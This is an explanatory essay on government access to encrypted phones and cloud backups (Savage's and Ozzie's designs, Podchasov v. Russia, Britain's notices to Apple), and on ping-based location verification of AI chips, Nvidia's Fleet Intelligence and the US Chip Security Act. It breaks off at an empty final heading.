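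Lawful hacking, which means breaking into phones through flaws that their makers have not fixed, soon became much cheaper. Steven Levy's 2018 Wired article cites a reported price of $900,000 for opening Farook's phone. That year, five security researchers wrote in Ars Technica that the company Grayshift would sell police an unlocking tool for $15,000. Press reports said the price covered 300 phones, or $50 each. Levy pointed out that this market depends on a steady supply of unfixed flaws, which criminals can exploit too. Supporters of built-in access can reasonably argue that a disclosed mechanism used with a court order is better than relying on such flaws.

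The number of phones that police cannot open is also uncertain. The FBI said it had been locked out of 7,775 devices in 2017, but admitted in May 2018 that it had counted some more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

### Savage's three-day wait

Some computer scientists wondered whether manufacturers could build phones that police could open one at a time but never in bulk. They concentrated on stored data because messages in transit looked like a much harder problem. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* quotes the Carnegie Endowment's group of former officials and researchers, which "could identify no approach" that seemed promising for such messages.

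In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, set out the most careful design. It leaves the phone's encryption unchanged.

1. The phone saves a copy of the owner's passcode in a component that its other software can write to but not read.
2. Police with a court order seize the phone and connect directly to this component, which nobody can reach over the internet.
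3. The component releases nothing until the police have had the phone for a set period, such as three days.
4. The manufacturer checks the police's authority and provides an authorisation that works only for that phone.
5. The component releases the passcode, and the police unlock the phone.

This is a form of key escrow, but the copy stays inside the owner's phone and there is no master key. A thief who stole the manufacturer's secrets would still have to take each phone and keep it for three days.

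The three-day wait does more to prevent secret searches than to limit the total number of searches. An agent who borrows a phone from a hotel room for an hour cannot open it, and an owner will notice a phone missing for three days. But police can keep a hundred phones in an evidence room and wait for all of them at the same time. US police made about 10 million arrests in 2018, and most of the people arrested presumably had phones. The law, rather than the wait, would keep most of those phones closed, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone.

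The wait also conflicts with the emergencies that officials cite when they ask for access. Comey imagined parents who could not understand why police holding their missing daughter's phone were unable to see whom she had been texting. Three days could be too long for her, though the wait would have made little difference in San Bernardino, where the FBI took almost four months to open the phone. After a kidnapping that ended badly, legislators would come under pressure to reduce the wait to a few hours, and manufacturers could do so in the next model without new technology.

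### Ozzie's encrypted PIN

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed a simpler design called CLEAR. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys, puts the public key, which can only encrypt, in every phone, and keeps the private key in a guarded vault. When an owner activates a phone, the phone generates a secret PIN, encrypts it with the public key and stores the result. Police who have the phone and a court order make the phone display the encrypted PIN, which they send to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's staff decrypt the PIN and return it, and the police use it to unlock the phone. A chip then permanently freezes the phone's contents, so nobody can tamper with the evidence or give the phone back to its owner as a surveillance device.

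Ozzie argued that this added no new kind of risk, because manufacturers already protect the keys they use to sign software updates. Susan Landau, a computer scientist and co-author of *Keys under doormats*, replied that manufacturers rarely use a signing key but would use an access key constantly. The Cato Institute's *Has Ray Ozzie Solved the Going Dark Problem* adds that a thief who misuses a signing key has to put false software on someone's device, where people may find it, whereas decrypting stolen data need not leave any public trace.

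When Ozzie presented the design at Columbia University in 2018, the cryptographer Eran Tromer found a way to trick the manufacturer into decrypting a stolen phone's PIN for a criminal. The criminal programs a second phone to display the stolen phone's encrypted PIN, then gets police to seize the second phone, perhaps by leaving it at a crime scene. The manufacturer decrypts the PIN for the police, who enter it into the second phone, which sends it to the criminal. Ozzie accepted that this was a flaw but thought he could fix it.

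Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies’ Framework*, concluded that Ozzie's CLEAR design was a sketch rather than a full proposal. A suspect could defeat it by installing an app that encrypted files a second time. Theft of a manufacturer's private key would put all of that manufacturer's phones at risk, although the thief would still need the phones themselves. The five researchers did not say that a safe version was impossible, but they did not find it plausible. They also thought it would be foolish to base legislation on such an incomplete design.

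### What physical possession leaves unanswered

The two designs respond differently to the five claims that make up the surveillance objection:

| Claim | Savage's design | Ozzie's design |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap access increases surveillance | Police must seize each phone and wait | Police must seize each phone and ruin it |
| Use spreads beyond the first purpose | Nothing prevents a shorter wait or a longer list of crimes | Nothing prevents a longer list of crimes |
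| Insiders or outsiders misuse it | A thief needs the phone, its own secret and three days | A thief needs the phone and the manufacturer's private key |
| Secrecy defeats oversight | The owner notices the missing phone, but the public sees no count | The owner finds the phone ruined, but the public sees no count |
| Fear changes behaviour and trust | Depends on whether people trust the manufacturer and the courts | The same, and every phone contains a self-destruct function |

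The need for physical possession is a substantial answer to the first claim. Neither design would allow anything like the phone tracking that Bankston and Soltani priced at four cents an hour, because officers would have to physically obtain each phone. Neither could have been used for the remote interception at Vodafone Greece.

Function creep is harder to prevent with engineering, since a phone cannot detect whether a warrant concerns a murder or someone distributing a leaflet. *Keys under doormats* raised the related problem of jurisdiction three years before either design appeared. If a manufacturer can open phones for American police, other governments will demand the same service. Bellovin and colleagues expected many of them to insist on unlocking centres inside their own borders, where the manufacturer would have less power to refuse. Apple set a precedent in 2018 when it moved the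 keys to Chinese users' iCloud accounts to China to comply with local law.

Checking requests would be difficult even in one country. The researchers writing in Ars Technica noted that a manufacturer would have to authenticate requests from some 15,000 American police agencies. *Keys under doormats* also argued that complicated access systems create new weaknesses. Steven Bellovin, one of its authors, wrote in *Keys Under the Doormat* (CircleID, 2015) that most security problems come from faulty code and that more complex systems have more faults. Landau has reported that when the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with CALEA, the US wiretap law, it found security problems in every one.

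Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford lawyer quoted by Stanford CIS, warned that Ozzie's self-destruct function would give police "a way to lean on you" to unlock the phone yourself. An owner might give up the passcode to avoid losing a phone worth several hundred dollars, even where the Fifth Amendment protects a refusal.

Supporters can answer part of the security argument from experience. Until Apple released iOS 8 in September 2014, it could extract data from locked iPhones when police brought a warrant. In *Report on Smartphone Encryption* (2015), the Manhattan district attorney's office said it wanted manufacturers to keep that ability, and stressed that it wanted no new technology and no government key. A thief would have needed both the phone and Apple's closely guarded process, and no theft of that process is publicly known. That record is encouraging, but it covers one company and far fewer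 requests than a legal mandate would produce.

Other researchers have tried to make access expensive on purpose. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019), in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, describe a scheme by Charles Wright and Mayank Varia in which police would have to spend between $1,000 and $1 million on computing power to read each message. A budget of $1 billion would therefore cover between a thousand and a million messages.

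Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler objected that a rich government could increase the budget. They also criticised Savage and Ozzie for relying on manufacturers to restrain the state, with no guarantee that the public would learn how often police used the access. In their own design, each phone secretly chooses other people's phones at random as its delegates. Courts, civil-rights groups and other custodians must help identify the delegates, and police must then find enough of those phones and get them to approve the unlocking. Thousands of searches would therefore involve many thousands of strangers and be hard to hide. But police would have to track down people with no connection to the crime, which is itself an intrusion.

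Even a perfectly secure design would leave the political choice of whether to allow government access. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) argues that people who treat privacy only as security have little to say about a system that gives access to the government and nobody else. To object to such a system, they would have to explain why an authorised search can still be wrong, which security critiques of Savage's and Ozzie's designs mostly do not do.

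### Podchasov and the other users

The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), considered whether a government may weaken everyone's protection to reach a few suspects. In July 2017 Russia's security service, citing six court decisions, ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide information for decrypting the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. The suspects had turned on "secret chats", which use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people talking have the keys. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without weakening encryption for all its users. A Russian court fined the company, and another ordered internet providers to block the app.

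Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the order with 34 other people. As in *Zakharov*, the Strasbourg court let him complain without proof that anyone had read his messages. Its reasoning on decryption went step by step:

1. Russia had legitimate aims, including national security and the prevention of crime.
2. Encryption protects private life and free expression, and helps people defend themselves against hacking and fraud.
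3. Decrypting the suspects' messages would apparently require weaker encryption for everyone, including people who posed no threat.
4. That would make indiscriminate surveillance technically possible, and criminals could exploit the weakness too.
5. Experts and public bodies had called for other methods of investigation that did not weaken encryption.

The court concluded that the duty to decrypt was not proportionate to Russia's aims. It found a violation of the right to private life and condemned the mass storage of messages and the security service's direct access to them. One group that intervened in the case had argued that the cost and labour of alternatives, such as examining seized devices, were an advantage because they force police to choose their targets. Bankston and Soltani had made much the same argument about following cars.

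The judgment does not settle whether a design like Savage's would be lawful. It concerned messages rather than locked phones, and the third step relied on evidence that Russia had failed to rebut. A government defending Savage's design could argue that police can open only a phone they have seized, so other users keep their privacy. Opponents would reply that every phone would contain the mechanism and that a flaw in it would expose everyone. The court would need to know how large that risk was, and Bellovin and colleagues said nobody could determine this from a design as incomplete as Ozzie's.

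### The European Union's encryption roadmap

EU officials have been looking for a form of access that could pass such a test. An expert group convened in 2023, with strong police representation, recommended "lawful access by design", meaning that companies would plan for police access when developing a technology. The group also wanted research into whether device makers could be required to build in access without making devices less secure. EDRi (2024), a network of European digital-rights groups, warned that device backdoors would "recklessly undermine the security of everyone".

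In June 2025 the European Commission published a broader plan for police access to data. The plan promised a technology roadmap in the second quarter of 2026 but did not announce a law requiring companies to break encryption, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Its Plan to Enable More Effective Law Enforcement Access*. The terms of reference in the Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* created a panel of up to 15 members and gave it 12 months. Its work covers devices as well as communications. The panel must look for methods that can target particular people and data, and assess whether each one works, respects fundamental rights and maintains cybersecurity.

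Those conditions closely resemble the concerns in *Podchasov*, but it is not clear that any method meets all of them. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer-emergency team, reported a joke, applauded by other security specialists, that the Commission had "a roadmap for the development of a square that is also round". CERT.at later called the expert group's report well argued, but only from the police's point of view, and complained that it offered no concrete solutions.

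EDRi's *Technical experts call on Commissioner Virkkunen for a seat on the table* (2025) describes how EDRi joined 39 organisations and 43 experts in asking to take part in the work. The Commission did reserve places for experts in cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and one for the EU's data-protection supervisor.

The European Parliament has been more protective of encryption in a separate dispute over scanning messages for child-abuse material. In July 2026 it moved to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats from the scanning rules, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026).

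### Britain's notices to Apple

The British government has gone further than the EU by using a power it already had. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain a way to provide access when officials obtain a warrant. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal the notice's existence without permission.

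In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice the month before. The dispute concerned backups and other files in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, rather than a feature in the iPhone's chips. Apple normally holds the keys to iCloud backups and can decrypt them for police. Users who turn on a setting called Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices, so Apple cannot decrypt their backups. The Post reported that Britain wanted access to such data from users worldwide. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain.

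Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, warned that backdoor access would give more power to Apple as well as to governments, and that the new US administration might use it too. Lear (2025), in *Alice and Bob Don't Live Here Anymore*, was less inclined to blame one side, arguing that officials and engineers differ on what would count as a catastrophic failure, and that researchers have proposed several interception methods that nobody has used.

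In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued another notice in September, this time limited to British users' data.

Cloud access involves no chip, and it lacks the safeguard that Savage and Ozzie both relied on. Police can read a phone's backup without seizing the phone, so they can search the backup remotely while the owner keeps using the phone and notices nothing.

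## How location checks on AI chips work and what they reveal

An operator on another continent can check an AI chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. The response time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. This check collects far less information than police get from reading a phone's backup, which they can also do without touching the device.

An indirect method such as timing is attractive because the obvious ones are easy to fool. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, compares three methods. GPS is the most precise, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and about $200 of equipment can fake them. Signals from mobile masts and wifi routers can locate a chip to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but the chip would typically need an antenna, and the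 networks are insecure. Timing is accurate only to within about 10 to 1,000 km. That can be enough for export enforcement, where the main question is which country a chip is in.

### From a reply time to a distance

A ping is a short message that one computer sends another to see how quickly it answers. Ping-based location verification adds a signature, so that the operator knows which chip replied:

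1. The operator sets up landmark servers at known places, preferably near large data centres.
2. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
5. Half the elapsed time, multiplied by the speed of light in optical fibre, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

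The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the signed answer in advance. Light covers about 200 km of fibre in a millisecond. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds for each leg:

4 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 400 km

The chip is therefore within about 400 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight, routers delay messages and the chip needs time to compute the signature.

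A 400 km circle around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so this one reading would not show which country the chip was in. A reply within 1 millisecond to a second landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would place the chip within 100 km of that city, and so in Malaysia. Showing that the chip is not in China is much easier. The island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 19 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. But Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

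### What a smuggler can fake

Suppose the owner of a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, wants a landmark in Singapore to place the chip within 400 km. The landmark would have to receive the reply within 4 milliseconds of sending its random number, but the number takes 13 milliseconds just to reach Shenzhen. The owner controls the network connection and can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot send the reply before the number arrives. Forwarding the number through a computer in Singapore would not help, because it would take just as long to reach Shenzhen.

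Delaying replies can still hide a chip's location. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes 200 milliseconds could have come from anywhere. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that regulators could treat such a vague result as a warning sign. This would also flag some honest owners with slow or congested connections.

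A fast connection can make a chip look nearer than it is if the operator estimates distance from typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit. IAPS gives the example of dark fibre, a private cable that avoids the usual congestion and detours. The physical limit also depends on the type of connection. Microwave links and hollow fibre carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious operator would take a 4-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip could be up to 600 km away.

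Stealing the key would defeat the check, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and very difficult to remove without highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel take the threat more seriously. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, they propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

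A simple way to avoid a location check is to disconnect the chip from the internet, since a data centre can train an AI model on a closed network. A chip that stops responding might be in Shenzhen, in a warehouse or on a scrapheap, so someone has to investigate in person.

### What an accuracy of 50 miles would take

Accounts of these checks often mention an accuracy of 50 miles, or about 80 km. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance, so the exchange, including the chip's signing time, would have to finish within 0.8 milliseconds. If signing took 1 millisecond, even a landmark in the next room could establish only that the chip was within 100 km. The operator could subtract the signing time, but that is safe only if no cheater can sign faster than the time subtracted.

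Locating a chip to within 50 miles (80 km) is therefore realistic when it has a fast connection to a nearby landmark server, but isn't guaranteed everywhere. Estimates of how many landmark servers a worldwide system would need go up to 500. Circles with a radius of 80 km around 500 servers would cover at most 10 million square kilometres, about 7% of the world's land. Data centres cluster near cities and cable routes, so well-placed servers could reach a much larger share of the chips.

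### What the operator learns

| Information | Where it comes from | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | The signature | Which individual chip answered |
| Time | The landmark's clock | When the chip was running and connected |
| Rough region | Reply times to one or more landmarks | Often the country, sometimes the area around a city |
| Network address | The internet connection | The internet provider or data-centre company, and often the city |
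| Customer | The maker's or seller's records | Who bought the chip, and whether it is where it should be |

The operator of the landmarks gets the first four items from the check itself. It learns the customer's name only if it also has the sales records, which the chip's maker and its distributors hold between them. A regulator learns whatever the operator has to report. Someone who rents the chip over the internet does not appear in any of these records.

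The check does not read the chip's data or the program it is running, because the reply contains only a signature on a random number. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip", or even exactly where the chip is. His claim about location considers only the timing of the reply. The network address can also reveal which company's building the chip is in, unless the owner hides the address by routing the connection through another computer, which would add delay.

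Checking the location of a single chip that stays in its rack is far less intrusive than tracking a phone. The combined results from many chips are more sensitive for a company. Checks on thousands of chips at one address show how much computing power their owner has there and when it came into use, which a competitor or a foreign ministry would like to know.

IAPS lists this among the possible uses. It suggests that regulators could detect large groups of chips in one region, which might mean that someone was training a model, and roughly estimate the model's size. It mentions the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in a US executive order of October 2023 that has since been revoked. The same paper denies that the method would allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring", on the grounds that it lets owners prove claims about where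 their chips are. That fairly describes a voluntary check, but if checks are mandatory, owners no longer choose whether to make a claim. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that even the servers of research institutions in Europe and Asia could come within reach of US regulators.

Some designs would reveal less. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check whether their neighbours are still there. These checks can show that machines sold together are still together without showing where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. However, a group diverted before installation would still pass the checks.

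Others make the opposite complaint, that location reveals too little to be useful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The location check has the same result in both cases. This protects the people who rent the chip but gives regulators a reason to ask for more information. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued separate rules on remote access to chips in other countries, and some researchers want chips to report on the computation itself.

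### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Chip companies already collect more than a ping would reveal. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia sells most of its chips to other companies, and in December 2025 it announced software that lets those companies monitor their chips. A headline on Nvidia's blog described the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as "Opt-In". Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that it became generally available for free in May 2026.

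According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Fleet Intelligence shows customers where in the world their processors are, monitors the condition of the machines and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them. Condition monitoring generally relies on readings such as temperature, power use and error counts. These readings can show how hard the chips are working and when a long job starts and stops, but not what a model is learning. A location check alone would not collect any of them.

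On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

Within a year, a maintenance tool that customers could decline became a condition of doing business. This comes close to function creep, because the tool's first purpose was real and customers were originally free to refuse it. But the new purpose was hardly a surprise. In *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, Mujtaba presented the launch as a response to smuggling, and Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the software could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia also announced the change openly, unlike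 the printer makers who added yellow dots to their customers' pages. Congress had not required any of this, although Nvidia was under investigation and its chief executive was about to testify.

Some of the affected companies will accept the software to get chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed screening. But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. This supports the argument that a reliable check could make trade easier for legitimate buyers, but it also shows that buyers have little choice once sales depend on the check.

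### The CSET study

The most thorough assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026 through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods included in-person, postal and video inspections, software that companies use to track equipment, and several ways of locating chips electronically.

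Only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence most resembles inventory software, a category CSET rejected, so it may be better at helping honest companies pass an audit than at catching dishonest ones.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Inspections never found more than pings. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections to follow up suspicious results. It called the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

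Other estimates give a sense of the scale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS figure of about $25,000 a year for each landmark. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critique by Mark Dalton published in November 2026, reports that CSET's analysis calls for 39 to 500 landmarks. Together these figures give:

39 × $25,000 = $975,000 a year
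500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At $25,000 each, even 39 landmarks would use almost all of that in the first year, so the estimate fits only a small network aimed at a few smuggling routes. None of these sums includes the cost of the investigators who would follow up on the results.

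Benefits are harder to estimate because nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. Tavenner cites one estimate that they sent over 450,000 to China in 2024 and 2025. Court cases and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but Feldgoise suggests that much more smuggling goes undetected. The true total is twice what investigators have found if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is hidden.

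CSET expected location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise said it was "unknowable" how much smuggling this would deter. The study warns that the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Some are clear from the design. Dalton notes that CSET acknowledged that chips can lose their connection, and that some export-controlled chips lack the secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, that would prove their identity. New signing circuits would be the most secure option, but companies cannot add them to chips they have already sold. Ordinary software would be the cheapest and least secure. CSET preferred firmware, which falls between the two.

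Dalton argues that opening a network path to the enclave could expose the confidential data it exists to protect. That risk depends on the design. The enclave does not need its own internet connection, because ordinary software on the server can carry the random number in and the signature out, but any new code that handles outside messages still gives attackers another possible target. Dalton also argues that attackers could overload the landmarks. This risk is clear, and such an attack could make thousands of honest owners look suspicious at once. Both are security risks and do not involve misuse by regulators.

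CSET advised BIS to let companies begin with any method that meets the four criteria and to consider requiring a particular one only after testing.

### Can chip makers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, has doubted that location checks on AI chips are feasible. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, and called for a review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 it described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

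Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist and chip designer who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account on 12 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives replied, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. The only evidence is therefore Foster's memory, and he wants the bill to pass.

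Independent experts told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology for location checks was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). Transformer describes a successful demonstration on H100 chips, with landmarks running on servers rented from Google. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia had acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited data, including location.

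The two positions are less contradictory than they sound. Nvidia may well be able to check an H100's location in a cooperative data centre, but the SIA also speaks for companies whose chips lack the necessary enclave. The bill as introduced gave the industry 180 days. IAPS thought six months might be enough for a firmware update, but major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. It was also fair to call a worldwide system facing determined smugglers "untested", but "infeasible" looks harder to defend after CSET's study, at least for chips that already have a suitable key.

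Nvidia has retreated further on whether the checks are needed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In October 2026 the company said the diversion that governments and journalists had found was insignificant. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

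### Who should run the servers?

Whoever runs the landmarks gets a record of which chips answered, when and from where, so the risk of surveillance depends more on who the operator is than on how precise the measurement is. CSET considered having BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties track where each chip is supposed to be and check that it is there. It wanted one organisation to stay responsible for each chip even after the chip changed hands, because otherwise each company in a chain of resellers could deny responsibility. That would require a lasting register of who has which chips, which would reveal more than the location checks do.

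If BIS ran the system, its officials could search all of it without asking anyone or telling anyone outside the agency. The European Court of Human Rights objected to this kind of direct access in Russia's SORM wiretapping system, although data centre addresses are far less private than telephone calls.

If Nvidia ran the location checks, officials would have to approach the company for the data, much as American police have to approach a telephone carrier. Supporters of the bill consider this a safeguard. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Nvidia would then be investigating its own sales, and it could lose revenue and face embarrassment each time it exposed a smuggling ring. It would also collect data on customers that make competing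 chips, such as Google.

CSET recommended that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect their reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. The recommendation is therefore mainly about honest reporting. It would benefit privacy only if the rules let the operator refuse improper requests, and refusing BIS would be risky because BIS could withdraw the operator's certification. A single operator for the whole industry would also hold a more complete map of the world's AI computing than any one manufacturer has, and foreign intelligence services would want to steal it.

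Splitting the records would reduce both dangers. The operator could use only chip numbers and reply times, while manufacturers and sellers kept the customers' names. They would supply a name only when a particular chip turned up in the wrong place. The Clipper scheme split its keys for a similar reason, but both key holders belonged to the executive branch. Here at least one record-keeper would be a private company, which could lose customers if it mishandled their names.

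## The Chip Security Act and what it would let the government know

While Nvidia was deciding to make foreign cloud companies use its monitoring software, Congress was considering whether to require such checks by law. The Chip Security Act would require some way to detect the diversion of advanced AI chips that companies export from the United States. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, which matters more for surveillance than the checks do.

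### What export enforcement is up against

Smugglers can deceive an inspector with fairly simple props. The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. An inspector counting the machines would presumably have found the right number, but a dummy server could not have produced the signed reply that a ping-based location check requires.

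The editorial also mentions a case that the Justice Department announced on 25 March 2026, in which two Americans and a Chinese citizen allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, closer to the price of an eight-chip server than of a single chip, so the 600 may be servers.

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that the total for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The later estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together averages about 225,000 a year, which is well above that median but within the range. Even 10,000 chips would matter, because that is enough to train a capable AI model.

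BIS has few people to look for smuggled chips. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, including Singapore and Malaysia, where investigators have suspected much of the smuggling. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would create work for ten more full-time BIS employees, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total by 2031. Prosecutors valued a single smuggling scheme at $170 million, about 14 times that total. Ten people cannot visit many data centres, which is a good reason to want chips that an operator can check remotely.

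Supporters say the bill would help enforce existing rules. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that China has repeatedly smuggled or diverted advanced American chips and that the bill would make current controls more effective. On this view, an honest buyer loses very little, because the checks would only confirm what the buyer had already told the seller.

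### From Huizenga's bill to the defence bill

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House on 15 May 2025. The original text would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before it was exported. Huizenga also drafted the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, which would have attached the bill to that year's defence bill, but the amendment did not become law.

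On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page for the bill, *Chip Security Act*. The new version doubled the deadline to one year and allowed on-site audits instead of location checks. Huizenga revised it again in June and offered it as an amendment to the House's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

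In July the bill's supporters expected it to be added to the Senate's defence bill too. *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that senior senators were preparing a package of changes that would include it and two other measures on China's access to chips. It also reported that the White House had not publicly stated a view on any of the three. Senate Democrats then blocked debate on the defence bill because of the war with Iran and its cost. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats voting against it because of the war, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). The unanimous committee vote is a better guide to what members thought about tracking chips than either of these votes, which show little about it.

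The measures gained momentum late in the year, when lawmakers began asking about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

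Five days later, on 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. It runs to more than 4,000 pages. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains divisions on water projects, forests and the State Department. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the chip provisions include new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that same week. Neither chamber had voted on the text when it was released. Members might have only days to read it, so they could miss a clause about a register.

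The June amendment is the most complete statement of what the sponsors wanted shortly before those negotiations. It differs from the 2025 bill in ways that affect surveillance, and the negotiators may have changed the wording again.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What must exported chips have? | Location verification | A mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted them |
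| What must companies report to BIS? | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has been tampered with | Failure to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country, if the final rule requires it |
| Who can BIS make supply data for its record? | Companies with an export licence or other authorisation | Almost anyone involved in making, selling, moving or guarding an exported chip |
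| What happens with later mechanisms? | The Secretary must require those found appropriate | The Secretary may require them |

### Audits, signed statements or pings

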